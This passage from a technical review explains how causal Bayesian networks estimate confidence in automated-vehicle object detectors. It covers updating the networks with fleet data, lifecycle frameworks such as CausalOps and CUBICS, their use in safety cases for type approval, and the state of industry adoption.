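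The fault tree becomes a Bayesian network in the way described in the second section. Experts fill in the first tables, and simulations can refine them. Three connected networks then estimate different parts of the confidence in the detector:

- The first covers the training data. It uses the share of samples that show relevant scenarios, together with the conditions of the ODD.
- The second adds the detector's own uncertainty. The car runs the same image through the neural network several times with random parts switched off, and measures how much the results vary.
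- The third adds the quality of the tests, which includes a comparison of the detector's outputs with the correct results.

During a drive, the car enters observations such as rain, road type and its own speed into the network. The network returns the probability that the evidence supporting the detector is good enough under these conditions. This is an ordinary query about association. The causal analysis supplies the network's arrows, but nobody calculates the effect of an intervention.

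Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance demonstrated the network in the CARLA simulator, on a car with a camera and lidar, while a program changed the weather. The network produced confidence values throughout the drive, which shows that the method runs. They give no figures on whether the values are right. To find out, they would have to collect the moments when the confidence was, say, 90% and check whether the detector was correct in about nine out of ten.

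The inputs also call for caution. The measure for the training data is a share, so 500 relevant images out of 1,000 score ten times as high as 5,000 out of 100,000, although the second set contains ten times as many relevant images. The team also uses decision trees, which learn simple rules from data, to refine the limits of the ODD from simulated drives. One rule puts the car outside its ODD above about 44 km/h. Another, for the same light and fog, puts it back inside above about 57 km/h if there is little rain. The two rules contradict each other, and a car should not reach either speed while parking. An engineer with the causal graph at hand should reject such rules.

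*Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) recommends separating this kind of estimate from the part of the system that enforces safety limits. The model passes its predictions and uncertainty to a safety filter, which accepts, changes or rejects the planned action under its own assumptions. In the parking example, a low confidence value might make the car creep or stop, but the emergency brake would work regardless. An error in the network could then make the car drive too slowly or too fast, but could not disable the emergency brake.

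### Keeping the model up to date

A causal model that was accurate at release can become inaccurate when developers retrain the detector, a lens ages, or the fleet moves to a city with more cyclists. Developers should therefore update its probability tables with data from vehicles in operation.

Updating a single table row is simple. Suppose the second sensor missed 64 of 1,000 distant objects in dense traffic before release, and the fleet later records 45 misses among 500 more. The pooled estimate is 109 out of 1,500, or 7.3%, and the system's predicted misses rise from 1.86 to 2.03 per 10,000. Before pooling, engineers should ask whether the sensors have changed. If the true rate were still 6.4%, a sample of 500 would contain 45 or more misses less than 2% of the time. If the sensors are getting worse, the field rate of 9% is a better estimate than the pooled figure.

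Someone has to notice this and be responsible for acting on it. *CausalOps*, by Maier and colleagues, treats the causal model as a product with a life cycle, as software companies do with their programs. The team that builds the model arranges the project, then creates, tests and publishes the model. The users then operate and monitor it, and everyone documents their part. During monitoring, the users collect the model's errors and new data, which they and the clients use to revise the requirements for the next version.

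Two documents in this cycle are particularly useful for safety work. An elicitation report records which experts the team asked and why the team drew or left out each arrow. If engineers later learn from the fleet that a condition is missing, they can look up whether anyone considered it. A release configuration records which versions of the data and documents belong to each version of the model. Without that record, engineers might use a table measured on last year's detector to predict misses by this year's detector.

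*CausalOps* defines eight roles, from the moderator of expert interviews to the user, though one person can fill several. Maier and colleagues call the framework a first draft. Their automotive example is hypothetical, so it does not show how much work it takes to maintain a model or whether the monitoring catches errors in time.

In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) propose dividing the ODD into situations, such as rainy nights, and keeping a separate estimate for each component in each situation. This avoids a Bayesian network of the whole system, which they argue is particularly hard to build and maintain. New data update only the estimates for situations in which the data may have arisen. The data could come from shadow mode, in which a component runs in the car without influencing it.

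The team tested the method on BDD100K, a public dataset of driving images, using a recent version of the YOLO detector. The estimate is (found + 1) / (total + 2), the same kind of rule that Werling and colleagues use for sensor channel failures.

| Situation | People in the images | People found | Estimated detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All situations | 24,650 | 16,101 | 65.3% |
| Clear day | 4,242 | 2,758 | 65.0% |
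| Rainy night | 375 | 218 | 58.1% |
| Foggy dawn or dusk | 22 | 5 | 25.0% |

An engineer who saw only the overall rate would not notice the problem with fog. The foggy row has only 22 people, so its true rate could lie anywhere between about 10% and 44%. Even that range may be too narrow, because it assumes that the detector finds or misses each person independently, and several of the 22 may appear in the same image. The sensible response is to collect more foggy images or to keep the car out of fog until more are available.

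If the car's estimate of the situation is uncertain, the method splits each result among the possible situations by probability. With an 80% probability of clear weather and 20% of fog, a miss counts as 0.8 of a miss in clear weather and 0.2 in fog. This ignores the fact that a miss makes fog more likely. If the detection rate is 65% in clear weather and 25% in fog, the correct share for fog is 35%. The split therefore makes the situations look more alike than they are. Herd and colleagues observed a similar effect when they deliberately assigned results from clear days to foggy dawns, which made the detector look better in fog.

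Keeping the components separate can also hide shared causes of error. This would make little difference in the two-sensor network, where multiplying the sensors' average miss rates gives 1.76 system misses per 10,000 objects, compared with 1.86 when traffic density is included. In the previous section's example of spray from lorries, however, multiplying the average rates would give 1 double miss per 10,000 instead of 25. Herd and colleagues leave the combination of several components to future work, so their method cannot yet replace a network that models these dependencies. Because the method uses observed rates, it also cannot separate the effect of fog from the effects of other conditions that differ at dawn, although the rates are enough to decide where to collect data or restrict driving.

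Both approaches depend on identifying what the detector missed. The BDD100K images came with labels, but a car on the road has no labels to check its detections against. Comparison with another sensor may reveal a miss, but not when all the sensors missed the same object.

### Causal models in the safety argument

*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) notes that international regulation requires developers of automated vehicles to provide a safety argumentation for type approval, an authority's permission to sell a vehicle model. This argument, also called a safety case or an assurance case, breaks the claim that the vehicle is safe enough into smaller claims and supports each with evidence. The paper proposes building the argument alongside the design instead of afterwards.

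A causal model can structure part of this argument. Suppose developers claim that the risk in fog is acceptable because the car slows to 40 km/h. An assessor who receives only a total risk from a simulation can do little except accept or reject it. With a causal model, the assessor can ask whether the car recognises fog reliably, whether test data support the table for missed objects, whether lower speed causes more vehicles to follow closely, and why the graph has no arrow from fog to the brakes. Each question concerns one node or arrow, so the developers can answer it with a specific test or reason.

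Burton made an early version of this argument in 2022, when he proposed the causal model from the third section as a basis for assurance cases and defined four categories of evidence for them. In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) look for the causes of uncertainty in assurance arguments for autonomous systems in general, and for the gaps that keep these systems from reaching the same level of integrity as conventional safety-critical systems. Two of the three also worked on the Structural Causal World Models described in the second section, which are a concrete proposal for reducing this uncertainty.

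Zou and colleagues explain that developers use different models when they write requirements, simulate the car, monitor it on the road and argue for its safety, and that each may define uncertainty, operating limits or acceptable risk differently. For example, the perception team might define fog as visibility below 200 metres and the simulation team as visibility below 100. The safety case could then cite simulations that never covered the range from 100 to 200 metres. If such a model required all teams to use the same variable with the same limits, they would discover the gap when they connected their work. Zou and colleagues also want to use the model to verify probabilistic guarantees and monitor the system in operation.

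Burton and colleagues expect that extensions to conventional assurance may help reduce the gaps if developers combine them in one framework, but they do not claim that this would close the gaps.

Much of the remaining uncertainty is about the model's structure. As *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* points out, better-calibrated probabilities cannot recover a hazard the model does not represent, such as the misted lens in the previous section. The paper concludes that safety claims should remain conditional on their assumptions, such as those about operating conditions and the limits of uncertainty. In a safety case, developers would list these assumptions next to the calculated risk and explain how the car or its operator will detect when one fails.

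### Use in industry and by regulators

Companies are interested in causal models. Engineers from Bosch and Volvo Cars worked on several of the models described earlier. *CausalOps* has four authors, two of whom work at the German company e:fs TechHub, and it acknowledges feedback from an employee of Volkswagen Commercial Vehicles. Daniel Ebenhöch, who appears in an episode of the Causal Bandits Podcast, leads a team at e:fs TechHub that is developing general software for calculations with structural causal models.

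These projects are evidence of research and development, well short of routine use. None of the reports on them describes a manufacturer releasing a vehicle, or an authority approving one, on the basis of a causal Bayesian network. BMW's Level 3 system comes closest, because the safety framework that Werling and colleagues describe includes a Bayesian network. Their published figures are only illustrative.

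Type-approval rules require a safety argument but not a causal model, and developers can also build the argument from other evidence. According to Gansch and colleagues, ISO 21448 recommends STPA and cause trees together with statistics on how often triggering conditions occur. Herd and colleagues write that complete statistical evidence for a whole system is typically neither available nor required in current practice. Safety cases combine numbers for selected components with qualitative reasoning for the rest. For now, a causal model is therefore most likely to support one claim in a safety case, such as the benefit of a lower speed in fog, alongside test results and expert analysis.
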